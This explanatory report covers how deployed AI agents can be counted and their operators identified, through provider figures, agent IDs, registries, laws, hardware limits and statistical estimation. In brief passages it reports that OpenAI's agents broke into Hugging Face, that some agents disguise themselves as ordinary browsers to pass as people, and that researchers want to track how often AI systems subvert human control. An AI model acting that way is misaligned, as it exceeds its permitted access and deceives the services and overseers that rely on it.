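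Outsiders also have to trust the companies' figures. Anthropic chose which measurements to publish and used its own model to classify the tool calls. A developer has reasons to make its agents look both capable of long independent work and well supervised. Anthropic did publish some unfavourable results, such as the decline in long turns and the errors in Claude's judgements, but nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis.

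Because the logs can contain private code or medical records, even Anthropic's own researchers couldn't manually inspect the data behind the classifications. They also excluded any group of tasks that too few customers performed. This protects those customers' privacy but hides rare uses, which may include the most dangerous ones.

### What providers could publish

Anthropic recommends that developers invest in monitoring their agents after release, and that companies work together on ways to link API requests into sessions without exposing what users wrote. It opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, because experienced users tend to monitor the agent and step in when necessary. If regulators accept that argument, they will need figures on interruptions as well as approvals.

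For agents inside laboratories, some researchers want AI companies to track how their research staff divide their time, how much of their research budget they spend on capital such as computing equipment, and how often AI systems subvert human control. They also want independent organisations to track such measures, with government support. These figures would show how far AI has taken over research work, which a count of 30,000 agents can't do because the agents might be running essential experiments or repeating failed tests.

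To help count agents in use, a provider could publish five figures for each product: the number of sessions, their average length, the peak number running at once, the share with full automatic approval, and the number of accounts. It could calculate all five from timestamps, settings and account records, without a person or model reading any conversations. Privacy is therefore a weak reason to withhold these figures for a provider's own products. It is still a serious obstacle on the API, where the provider has to interpret the text to guess whether a person is involved.

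Suppose a provider reported 12 million sessions a day with an average length of 10 minutes. Outsiders could work out that about 83,000 instances were running at once, on average. If 30% of sessions used automatic approval and lasted three times as long as the others, those sessions would account for 56% of the running instances, or about 47,000. Outsiders could calculate this only if the provider published the average length separately for sessions with and without automatic approval.

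## Finding out who runs an agent

The accounts in an AI provider's records belong to whoever pays for the model, which may not be the person or company that set the agent running. Suppose a furniture wholesaler wants to win back lost customers. Its sales manager opens HubSpot Breeze, fills in a template, and sets up an agent that emails any customer whose orders have dropped. Breeze supports only OpenAI's models and picks one automatically. Five parties then have a part in each email:

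- The model developer, OpenAI, trained the language model.
- The product developer, HubSpot, built the platform that turns the model into an agent.
- The operator, the wholesaler, put the agent to work.
- The user, the sales manager, wrote its instructions.
- The host, perhaps a cloud company, owns the computers on which the agent runs.

The usual counting methods would attribute this one agent to four different parties:

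| Method | Party it would probably identify | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Product catalogue | HubSpot | The catalogue lists products |
| Model provider's logs | HubSpot | The requests probably arrive under HubSpot's API key |
| Web traffic | The host | A website sees the address of the machine that sent the request |
| Survey | The wholesaler | Researchers ask companies what they run |
| Company login records | The sales manager | The agent may act under her account |

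If a thousand firms set up similar agents, the catalogue would still list one product and OpenAI might see one customer, while a complete survey would find a thousand operators. Staufer and colleagues describe such agents as joint products of the platform and the business. Neither has a complete view of the agent, because HubSpot can't foresee every use and the wholesaler can't inspect the model.

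Staufer and colleagues call the business in this arrangement the "deployer", while Chan, Ezell and colleagues' *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) uses the word for the company that runs a system and serves it to users, which here would be HubSpot or OpenAI. A rule that made "deployers" register could therefore produce one entry or a thousand, depending on which definition it used.

People harmed by an agent also need to find out who runs it, so that a court can hold that person or company responsible. According to the trade publication Forkast, a US appeals court ruled on 4 August 2026 that AI agents are tools rather than persons under the main federal law against computer misuse, and a California law prevents people from shifting liability to the AI itself.

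### What an identifier would contain

Chan and colleagues assess three ways to find out who uses agents, where, how and why. The first is an agent identifier, a label on an agent's outputs that shows that an AI is involved and possibly which one. The label could be a watermark on a picture or an extra line of text in a web request. The second is real-time monitoring, in which the company that runs the agent checks its actions as they happen. The company might, for example, hold a large payment until the user confirms it. The third is activity logs, which store an agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators can later reconstruct what it did. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents, unlike human agents, can be designed to keep such records automatically.

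Monitoring doesn't require storage, so a company can do it even for customers who forbid logs. But logs are better for finding an operator after harm has occurred, because the harm may go unnoticed for weeks.

*IDs for AI Systems*, also led by Alan Chan, describes the identifier in more detail. The company that runs the agent for its users would issue the ID. It would consist of a code for the system, such as a particular version of ChatGPT, and a code for the instance, which in that paper roughly means one chat session. The ID would also contain or link to other information, tentatively a description of the system and its test results, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or were created by it.

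The last item would help investigators trace agents that start other agents. In one of the paper's scenarios, a scammer's agent creates several more agents, some through other providers, and each makes fraudulent phone calls. The phone company records the agents' IDs, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user.

Websites, phone companies and other agents could read an agent's ID when dealing with it, and regulators and auditors might see the ID later in records, though they wouldn't all see the same information. The suggested contents leave out the user's name, which the paper describes as appropriate only where the stakes are high, such as when a company connects an AI system to critical infrastructure. Usually, an investigator would take the ID to the company that issued it and ask whose account it belonged to.

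An ID is useful only if others can check it. Someone could alter it in transit, forge a new one, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and digital signatures protect against forgery. To stop people from reusing genuine IDs, the issuer would have to bind each one to the outputs it belongs to. Even a verified ID may contain outdated information. According to the paper, by April 2024 OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system's safety documentation.

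Counting these IDs would be a poor way to count agents. Every new chat and every regenerated answer would get its own ID, so a person who asked for five versions of a letter could account for five IDs. The links between related IDs would let someone counting them group them together, but users could avoid creating these links by copying text into a new chat by hand.

### Directories of agents

Several kinds of register exist or are under development, and some help software find agents. *AgentHub* (2025) describes the Agent Name Service as a proposed directory modelled on the system that translates website names into network addresses. The NANDA Index is a similar project whose entries, of at most 120 bytes, point to fuller descriptions elsewhere.

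Who vouches for a NANDA entry depends on which registry it comes from. *Beyond DNS* (2025) describes registries where a company's own compliance staff check its agents, others where accredited bodies check agents for a whole industry, and public registries that rely on automated rules. An organisation may list the same agent in both a private and a public registry, so adding up the registries' entries would count some agents twice.

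An entry in a directory like this means somebody wanted other software to find the agent. The wholesaler's agent contacts customers itself and doesn't need anyone to find it, so it would probably not be listed.

Identity products for companies rely less on people's willingness to register their agents. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) describes Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a company directory that automatically lists every agent staff create in Copilot Studio or Azure AI Foundry, two Microsoft platforms. An entry shows that someone at the company built an agent on one of these platforms, but not that the agent has ever done any work. The operator is obvious because the directory belongs to one company, but the public can't see the directory. An agent built with Breeze wouldn't be added automatically.

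The US standards agency NIST is considering how companies should manage AI agents' identities, and *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to work on this. The project would adapt the systems that companies already use to control who can log in to what, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, and Ryan Galluzzo, one of its authors, is due to discuss the next steps on 10 November 2026, according to the programme entry for his talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

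A few registers would name the operator publicly. *AICID* (2026) presents a prototype register for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each record would contain the agent's name and type, its underlying model, its publications, and its human operator. A journal could ask for the agent's identifier when someone submits a paper, but this would cover only agents whose operators admit to using them.

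### 173,473 registrations on blockchains

The best evidence of what happens when anyone can register an agent comes from ERC-8004, a standard for listing agents on a blockchain (a public ledger that no single organisation controls). It launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Each registration creates a numbered digital token that records the owner's wallet (an account on the blockchain) and, optionally, a link to a file describing the agent.

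Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file | 29% | 83% | 27% |
| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |

The last row comes closest to showing agents that someone could use. Across the three blockchains it amounts to

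0.03 × 32,343 + 0.04 × 90,145 + 0.15 × 50,985 ≈ 12,200

or 7% of all registrations. The paper's abstract calls these services "live", but its classification depends on whether the file declares a service, so some of the 12,200 may not work. On BNB Smart Chain, nearly 70% of the declared services are ordinary web services, and some of those could be websites with no agent behind them. The 7% also isn't a strict upper limit, because an agent can run without a valid file.

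Owners are unlikely to fill in the blank entries later. Among owners on Ethereum who added a missing link after registering, 92% did so within a day. More than 13,000 of Ethereum's registrations also date from launch day, when people had reasons to register that had little to do with running an agent, such as curiosity or the hope that an early token would gain value.

*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 entries, all created within 7.7 hours. Of these, 2,144 had a link, and only 72 of those links led to a readable description. The entries belonged to 394 wallets, an average of about 25 each, and the ten wallets with the most entries held 51.4% of the total.

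The 394 wallets do not necessarily belong to 394 operators, because one person can have many wallets and a platform can register agents for other people. On Base, a wallet associated with a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 registrations and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. Counting only the first recipients would attribute nearly 7,000 agents to one owner.

Ownership looks evenly spread on BNB Smart Chain, where the top 1% of wallets hold only 12% of the agents, but two templates account for 85% of the agents with a usable description. Thousands of customers may have signed up for the same two products, or a few people may have registered the same agents from thousands of wallets. The ownership figures alone don't show which explanation is right.

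*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, its address, its software version, the tasks and payments it may carry out, and evidence of its past behaviour, rather than being just a name or a wallet. The paper also cites a second study of ERC-8004, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, which likewise found many registrations and little activity.

### Which laws require registration

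Neither the European Union nor the United States appears to require anyone to register an AI agent simply because it is an agent. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, in fields such as employment and credit. According to Forkast, the EU has postponed the duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Whether a system is high-risk depends on the field it is used in, so a simple chatbot and an autonomous system can both qualify. An agent that rejects job applicants would fall under these rules, but the wholesaler's agent probably wouldn't.

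Since August 2026, another duty has required agents that interact with people to disclose that they are AI. The wholesaler's customers therefore learn that an AI wrote to them, but not who is responsible for it.

In the United States, two proposals would create very different lists. On 29 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the AI AGENT Act, which covers agents that act for users on online platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026), these agents and their providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could later remove them from the registry. The registry would also track "designations", a user's choice of an agent to act for them. If a million people chose the same shopping agent, the registry could record one provider,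 one agent and a million designations. The number of designations would be the most useful figure for counting operators.

The second proposal is the Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced on 3 September after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. It would direct NIST to write standards for how organisations keep a continuous, machine-readable inventory of their own agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The standards would also cover how to verify who built and operates each agent without relying on the vendor's word, according to Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office. The US cybersecurity agency would help ensure that civilian federal agencies apply them. This could produce a good government inventory, but neither source mentions a national register, so someone would still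 have to collect the totals from each organisation.

China may be closer to a registration duty. Three government bodies issued guidelines on agents on 8 May 2026, according to Xinhua. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that agents in high-risk sectors such as healthcare will face government filing requirements, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. For agents in general, the guidelines only discuss research into registration platforms and digital identities, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs.

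### Refusing agents that aren't registered

A voluntary register includes only the operators who choose to join. An entry can remain after its agent is gone, or stay the same when what it refers to changes, as when an MCP server moves to a new host under the same name. One operator can also hold many entries, as owners on Moltbook did.

Supporters reply that registration won't stay voluntary in practice if others refuse to deal with unregistered agents. *IDs for AI Systems* compares this to the certificates that let websites offer secure connections. No central authority required them, but browsers began to warn people away from sites without them, and certificates became normal. Banks could likewise demand an ID before an agent moves a large sum, and websites could slow down agents without one.

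The comparison is imperfect because a website can't hide the lack of a certificate from a browser, but an agent without an ID can pretend to be a person. Some agents already do this by posing as an ordinary Chrome browser. A shop that wants to refuse unregistered agents therefore has to recognise them first, without turning away human customers. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests using the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots as a temporary measure, though it notes that software is getting better at solving them.

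The Warner draft relies more on rewarding providers that register. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), large platforms would have to maintain an interface for agents on fair terms, and providers would register before using it. An unregistered agent could still try the ordinary website, so the number of providers that register would depend on how much better the interface is. *IDs for AI Systems* argued in 2024 that agents worked more reliably through dedicated connections than by clicking through web pages, but products like ChatGPT Agent have since made clicking through pages much more practical.

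Legal protection is another possible reward for registering. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* proposes three tiers of registration. The lowest would give an agent only a unique identifier. The next would offer legal protections, with limited liability as an incentive to register, and courts could remove that limited liability as a backstop. This would appeal to businesses that fear lawsuits, but those businesses are fairly easy to find anyway, and limited liability is of little use to an anonymous scammer.

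Refusing the unregistered also achieves little if anyone can register. ERC-8004 tries to solve this with public ratings, but Xiong and colleagues show that a single rating can move an agent's average anywhere. If an agent has nine ratings that average 90, an attacker who wants to reduce the average to 10 only has to submit a rating of

10 × 10 − 9 × 90 = −710

The register accepts it because the standard sets no sensible limits. Submitting a rating typically costs about five cents on Ethereum and less than one cent on the other two blockchains. Between 59% and 91% of the reviewers, depending on the blockchain, showed signs of belonging to coordinated groups of fake accounts. A register has to check who is behind an entry before others can rely on it, and those checks would also let the register count operators. Chan and colleagues mention a precedent in finance, where the US futures regulator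 collects the identities of traders above a certain volume so it can combine their accounts at different brokers.

### Privacy and small developers

Identity checks create a record of what people do through their agents. An ID that stays the same for months would let companies follow an agent from site to site, much as cookies let them follow a browser. Tracking an agent that shops, books doctor's appointments and reads the news for someone would reveal a lot about that person, even if the ID didn't include a name. *IDs for AI Systems* also warns that governments could force providers to reveal the users behind particular IDs, and that a stolen ID could lead to accusations against an innocent person.

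Chan and colleagues suggest collecting more information only where the risk is higher, and giving most parties summary statistics instead of individual records. Summary statistics would suit people who want to count agents, since they need only totals. But somebody would still have to hold and protect the individual records.

A strict ID requirement could hurt small developers. People who run agents on their own computers have no provider to issue an ID, so they would be excluded or pushed towards a large company's product. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests a free, automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates to websites. But a service that automatically issues IDs to anyone would do little to verify who they are.

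The AI AGENT Act would also impose compliance costs on startups. Senator Mark Warner's office says the act would let them compete on equal terms with the biggest technology companies, and guaranteed access to large platforms would certainly help. But they would have to secure users' data, avoid using it for advertising, and keep real-time records of their agents' actions. Davis Wright Tremaine expects these duties to push providers towards subscriptions and other fees. DLA Piper's summary mentions a minimum size for platforms but none for agent providers, so a three-person company might have the same duties as Google.

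These drawbacks are a good reason to start with a narrow requirement. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and would still allow agents without IDs to use services. A register limited in this way could give a useful count of agents that make large payments, but not of all agents.

### Operators who stay off the register

To find an operator who hasn't registered, investigators need records from several companies. The website or phone service that dealt with the agent has logs, the host knows who rents the computer, and the model provider knows who pays for the model. Investigators may need a warrant for some of these records, and the company may have already deleted them.

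Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could watch for very large deployments, which use enough computing power to stand out. This would miss a single agent that runs a downloaded model on a home computer, which leaves no records with a cloud company or a model provider.

Investigations also find operators one at a time, usually after someone has noticed harm, so the operators they identify aren't a representative sample. Measuring how many agents a register misses doesn't require identifying their operators. If a bank recognised 500 agents by their behaviour and found 200 of them registered, it could estimate the register's coverage at 40% among the agents that visit it. That estimate would probably be too high, because agents disguised well enough for the bank to miss are also the least likely to be registered.

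## Estimating a total

Every agent needs a chip to run its model, including agents whose operators appear in no register. The supply of AI chips therefore limits how many agents can run at once. Estimating a realistic total within that limit requires correcting the partial counts for false entries, missing agents and duplicates.

### The ceiling set by hardware

Li and Bye calculate such a ceiling from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor. A shortage of this memory limits how many AI chips the industry can make. Memory also limits how many agents a chip can serve, because the chip has to hold the model plus a working record of what each agent has read.

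They convert the memory that suppliers should ship from 2025 to 2027 into a number of GB300s, a recent Nvidia chip, and then multiply:

agents at once = GB300-equivalent chips × agents per chip

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a page listing the group's research, gives the range from Li's full report as 33 to 171 million agents on frontier models. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model that anyone can download.

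These results allow a rough reconstruction of the inputs. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that one GB300 ran 57.5 agents at once in a benchmark that used DeepSeek V4 Pro. If Li used a similar figure, the number of chips is about

1.9 billion / 57.5 ≈ 33 million

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* counts 3.4 million GB300s and slightly older GB200s at the end of 2025. Together they provided roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Dividing the two frontier totals by 33 million chips gives only one to five agents per chip.

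| Model | Implied agents per chip | Agents at once | Full-time workers with the same hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, low estimate | 1.0 | 33 million | 139 million |
| Frontier, high estimate | 5.2 | 171 million | 718 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57.5 | 1.9 billion | 8.0 billion |

The last column multiplies the number of agents by 168/40, or 4.2, to convert nonstop operation into 40-hour weeks. Li and Bye round the two frontier figures to 140 million and 700 million.

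The choice of model has by far the largest effect on the total. Switching from a frontier model to DeepSeek multiplies the total by 11 to 58. The range for frontier models is wide, probably because their owners don't publish how many sessions a chip can serve. Li's report also uses the cost of an agent-hour, presumably to infer the number of sessions per chip from prices.

The number of agents per chip also depends on the measurement method. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes the benchmark behind the 57.5, which replays recorded coding sessions of up to 200 turns and adds simulated agents until the system becomes too slow. The minimum speed can be 20 or 180 tokens per second for each agent, depending on the level of service, and a chip can serve far more agents at the lower speed. The simulated tools respond with a median delay of one second, according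 to NVIDIA, but a real agent may wait ten minutes for tests to finish, which leaves the chip free to serve others.

Nvidia tuned the GB300 for this benchmark, so a typical data centre may do worse. A GB300 running the model Kimi K3 achieved about half the throughput that Epoch AI's newer index of chip performance predicted, according to a Russian news article about the index, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). An error of the same size in Li's estimate would reduce the frontier range to 17 to 86 million agents.

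Converting different chips into GB300s adds more uncertainty. Epoch's index treats one GB300 as equal to 8 H200s, an older Nvidia chip, but Wccftech's figures imply that it equals 41. The two comparisons use different workloads, and Artificial Analysis had to configure the H200 without Nvidia's tuning. Future chips could raise the total, since Epoch expects Nvidia's next platform to serve 2.2 times as many agents per chip as the GB300.

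### How much of the capacity agents would use

The ceiling would be reached only if all the hardware were installed and did nothing except run agents. Li and Bye acknowledge that slow data centre construction could delay the hardware's use. Companies also need chips to train models and to run chatbots, video generators and recommendation systems. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI.

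Li and Bye's revenue figures allow a rough check on demand. At current prices, they estimate, selling a fifth of the capacity would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. But even if the leading developers keep growing fivefold each year, their annual revenue will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. At the same prices, that would pay for between

20% × 1 / 5.3 ≈ 3.8% and 20% × 1 / 2.6 ≈ 7.7%

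of the capacity, or 1.3 to 13 million frontier agents. Some of the revenue will come from chatbots, which lowers the number. Falling prices would raise it, possibly by a lot, since Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 47% per quarter since 2023.

A second check is how heavily existing chips are used. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that all of China's AI services, apart from training, would need about 237,000 H100 chips running nonstop, or about 8% of the 2.8 million the country may have. The 2.8 million figure rests on a guess that 20% of the chips are working at any moment. A guess of 10% would have given 5.6 million, and 30% would have given 1.9 million. A colleague who counted chip shipments independently arrived at 2.7 million, which supports the estimate, though the agreement may be partly luck.

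The comparison with human workers is weaker still, because it counts only hours. *Counting AGIs*, an earlier essay on the same question, likens adding 100 million AI systems to nearly doubling the US workforce, but only if each is as productive as a typical American worker. Current agents are faster than people at some tasks and slower at others. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) puts them at 10 to 100 times human speed on code and documents, but notes that they need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as a person to operate ordinary software. In a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Publications*, six models were tried on the group's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

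### Correcting for false positives

Counts from below have the opposite problem, because they start with real observations that may be wrong. Suppose that a website's detection software flags 2% of visits as agents. Some of those visitors are people, and some agents get past the software. Two numbers describe these errors:

- Sensitivity is the share of agent visits that the software flags.
- Specificity is the share of other visits that it correctly leaves unflagged.

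Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect medical test to estimate how many people have a disease. They correct the result with a formula called the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If no agents visited at all, the software would still flag a share of visits equal to 1 − specificity. The top of the fraction subtracts these false positives from the observed share. The bottom is the difference between the chance of flagging an agent and the chance of flagging anyone else, so it scales the remainder up to include the agents that the software missed. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99%, the true share is

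(0.02 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.59 ≈ 1.7%

With a specificity of 98.5%, it is 0.005 / 0.585, or about 0.85%. The table shows what happens in 100,000 visits.

| | Specificity 99% | Specificity 98.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Visits the software flags | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Of these, not agents | 983 | 1,487 |
| Of these, agents | 1,017 | 513 |
| Agent visits it misses | 678 | 342 |
| All agent visits | 1,695 | 855 |

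Lowering the assumed specificity by half a percentage point halves the estimate because other visits outnumber agent visits by at least 58 to 1, so even a tiny error rate produces about as many flags as the agents do. At a specificity of 98%, false positives would explain every flag and the estimate would be zero. Below 98%, the estimate would be negative, which would mean the assumed error rates can't be right for this site.

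Sensitivity matters much less here. If it were 50% instead of 60%, the estimate would be 2.0%, and if it were 70%, the estimate would be 1.4%. Specificity matters little once agents are common. If the software flagged 40% of visits, the two specificities in the table would give estimated true shares of 66.1% and 65.8%.

This estimates the same total as the formula N = R × p / c from the first section, where c is the sensitivity and p is the share of flags that are correct. In the first column p is 51%, and 2,000 × 0.51 / 0.6 gives about 1,700 again. But p depends on how common agents are, so a value from a busy travel site would be wrong for a local newspaper. Sensitivity and specificity are more likely to carry over between sites if similar agents and people visit both.

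A website can measure sensitivity by sending itself agents and checking how many the software flags. Statisticians call a count that includes such decoys plant-capture. *Plant-Capture Methods for Estimating Population Size from Uncertain Plant Captures* (2024) cites several studies that used it to count homeless people. The decoys have to resemble the agents that really visit, because software that catches 30 out of 50 ordinary browser agents may catch none that disguise themselves.

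Measuring specificity requires many visits known to have come from people. A test on 1,000 such visits would have a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, too wide to tell 99% from 98.5%. With 20,000 visits, the margin would be 0.14 points. Even a perfect correction would give the share of visits made by agents, not the number of agents.

### Estimating what two lists both miss

The correction for sensitivity doesn't help with a directory or a code search, because nobody knows how many agents either one missed. Biologists counting fish in a lake face the same problem, so they catch some fish, mark them and release them. If a quarter of the fish in a later catch are marked, the first catch probably contained about a quarter of all the fish.

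This is called capture-recapture, and it works with lists as well. Suppose that one list of agent deployments has 1,000 entries, another has 800, and 200 deployments appear on both. The first list contains 200/800, or 25%, of the deployments on the second. If it also contains 25% of all deployments, the total is

N = 1,000 × 800 / 200 = 4,000

The two lists together name 1,600 different deployments, so 2,400 are on neither. Chance alone gives this estimate a 95% margin of

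1.96 × √(1,000 × 800 × 800 × 600 / 200³) ≈ 430

in either direction. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018), which explains the formula, mentions that researchers have used the method to estimate the number of faults in large codebases. If two reviewers each find many bugs but few of the same ones, plenty probably remain. *Graph Size Estimation* (2012) uses it to estimate the number of members of a network. Applications to bots are harder to find, probably because lists of bots rarely meet the method's assumptions.

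The most troublesome assumption is that every deployment is equally likely to be listed. Famous agents tend to appear on every list. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, for example, focuses on the most widely deployed agents, and commercial directories will probably include those too. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The next table shows how the same two lists could come from a much larger population.

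| | First list | Second list | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous deployments | 200 | 200 | 160 | 250 |
| Obscure deployments | 800 | 600 | 40 | 12,000 |
| All together | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 4,000 |

Estimating the two groups separately gives 12,250 deployments, three times the combined estimate. Researchers should therefore split the lists by popularity, or by another property that affects the chance of being listed, before applying the formula. The split helps only if the deployments in each group have similar chances of being listed and enough of them appear on both lists. If 20 obscure deployments were on both lists instead of 40, the estimate for that group would double.

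Stein found complete overlap when he checked his MCP servers against two well-known lists. Using that overlap in the formula would give a misleading estimate in the same way, suggesting that he had missed no servers.

Other violations make the estimate too high:

- The lists avoid each other. If one covers agents on laptops and the other covers agents in data centres, they will have little in common even if both are nearly complete.
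- The researcher fails to match entries. One list might use an old name for OpenClaw, for example. Missing 50 of the 200 matches would raise the estimate from 4,000 to about 5,300.
- The population changes. If operators replace half of their deployments between the two lists, the overlap falls to 100 and the estimate doubles to 8,000, even though the number running at any moment stayed at 4,000.
- The lists contain things that aren't agents. Stein's two signs of AI assistance in code repositories overlapped no more than chance would predict, so the formula would give AI assistance in 195 of the 197 repositories he checked.

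*Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* (2018) cites methods for populations that change and for members with unequal chances of capture, but these need more data, such as repeated lists. A random sample like Afsar's draw of MCP servers would avoid the bias towards famous entries, but it can only represent the registry it came from.

### Counting the same agent twice

An agent can leave traces in several places. A coding agent, for example, may add its name to a commit, download an MCP server, open a website and send requests to a model provider. Adding up these traces would count the same agent four times and combine different units, such as commits and downloads.

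The first step is to convert every count to the same unit and date. The total then depends on how much the counts overlap. Suppose a statistics office has three accurate counts of instances running at the same moment: 300,000 from model providers' logs, 250,000 from a survey of firms, and 60,000 from an internet scan. If the overlap is unknown, the number of different instances the three methods found could be anywhere from 300,000, the largest count, to 610,000, the sum of all three.

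A small follow-up study could narrow this range. If the office asked a sample of the surveyed firms which providers they use, it might learn that 80% of their instances use a provider whose logs it already has. Only the other 50,000 would be new, so the logs and the survey together would cover 350,000. The office could then check how many of the scanned machines belong to surveyed firms or use the same providers. Even with these duplicates removed, the total would leave out instances that all three methods miss.

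Agents that start other agents can also inflate the total. If a research agent splits a question among 20 helpers that run for two minutes, the count could be one agent or 21. Counting all 21 makes sense when estimating the load on a data centre. When counting operators or tasks, researchers should group the helpers with the agent that started them.

### Short runs and changing definitions

Counters who look at different lengths of time will see different agents. Imagine a company with 10 agents that run all day and 1,000 that each run for one minute at a random time. At an average moment,

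10 + 1,000 × 1 / 1,440 ≈ 10.7

agents are running, so a scan would find almost only the permanent ones. The day's session log would contain 1,010 entries, 99% of them from the short runs. If the company split each short job into ten equal pieces, the log would grow to 10,010 entries while the scan stayed the same. A report that combines scans with session logs should therefore first convert the sessions to an average number running, using Little's law.

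Comparisons over time also need a fixed definition. Suppose an office counted 1,000 agents in 2025 and 3,000 in 2026, but widened its definition in between. If the old definition would have given 1,500 in 2026, the number of agents grew by 50%, and the wider definition accounts for the rest of the increase. Publishing counts under both definitions for one year lets readers connect the two series, but the first two editions of the AI Agent Index did not do this.

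Epoch AI's own estimates also measure different things, so the difference between them is not evidence of growth. The earlier *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that companies like OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. That figure measures work equivalent to a person's on tasks that AI could already do, while Li's later estimate of 33 to 171 million counts sessions on hardware that suppliers will ship by the end of 2027.

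### A rough range for agents running today

Output tokens offer one way to estimate how many agents are active now. The models behind OpenRouter's agentic keys generated about 0.2 trillion tokens a day in late September 2026, or 2.3 million per second. If each active agent received 60 tokens per second, about 39,000 were generating text at an average moment. At 20 tokens per second, the slowest level of service in the Artificial Analysis benchmark, the estimate is about 116,000.

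OpenRouter handles roughly 1% of the world's model use, by one estimate. If agents produce the same share of output elsewhere, the worldwide total is 4 to 12 million agents. But OpenRouter's customers are software developers, so agents probably produce a smaller share elsewhere. If that share is a quarter as large, the low end of the range falls to about 1 million. Agents also spend time waiting for tools. If they wait for half of each session, twice as many sessions are open as are generating text, and the high end rises to 23 million.

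The available hardware could support the estimated 1 to 23 million instances. The 1.5 million GB300s that existed at the end of 2025 could alone have run about 86 million agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the benchmark's rate. The weakest input is OpenRouter's 1% share, because halving it would double both ends of the range. The estimate also includes any ordinary programs that OpenRouter misclassifies as agents, and it doesn't distinguish agents that ask for approval from those that don't.

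### How to read a published count

Simple division can expose problems in a published number. McCarthy (2026), in *A New Definition of Hyperscale*, relays a forecast from the research firm IDC, where he works, that more than 1 billion agents will be in active use by 2029, about 40 times the number in 2025. That implies about 25 million in 2025. IDC also expects the billion agents to perform 217 billion actions and use 3.7 trillion tokens per day, which comes to

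3.7 trillion / 217 billion ≈ 17 tokens per action

or about a dozen words. An agent usually sends thousands of tokens at every step. Agentic keys on OpenRouter alone already used 18.7 trillion tokens a day in September 2026, five times IDC's forecast for the whole world in 2029. At least one of the forecast's figures must therefore be wrong or use an unusual unit.

The checklist below applies seven questions to both this forecast and Li and Bye's ceiling. The questions work equally well for Gravitee's total of 7.2 million business agents.

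| What to check | Li and Bye | IDC, via McCarthy |
|---|---|---|
| Unit: products, deployments, instances, sessions or accounts? | Sessions running at once | "Actively deployed" agents, which could mean deployments or instances |
| Date: when was this true, or when should it become true? | Once the memory shipped from 2025 to 2027 is in use | 2029 |
| Frame: what list or supply does the number come from? | Forecast memory shipments | McCarthy doesn't name one |
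| Definition: what qualifies as an agent? | A continuous session of a model like those behind Claude Code | No precise test |
| Error: how far off could it be? | A fivefold range for frontier models, and much more if the model changes | No range |
| Autonomy test: does it separate agents that need approval from those that don't? | No | No |
| Interest: does the counter gain from a high or low number? | A research group with no agents to sell | Akamai, which published the article, sells distributed computing for agents |
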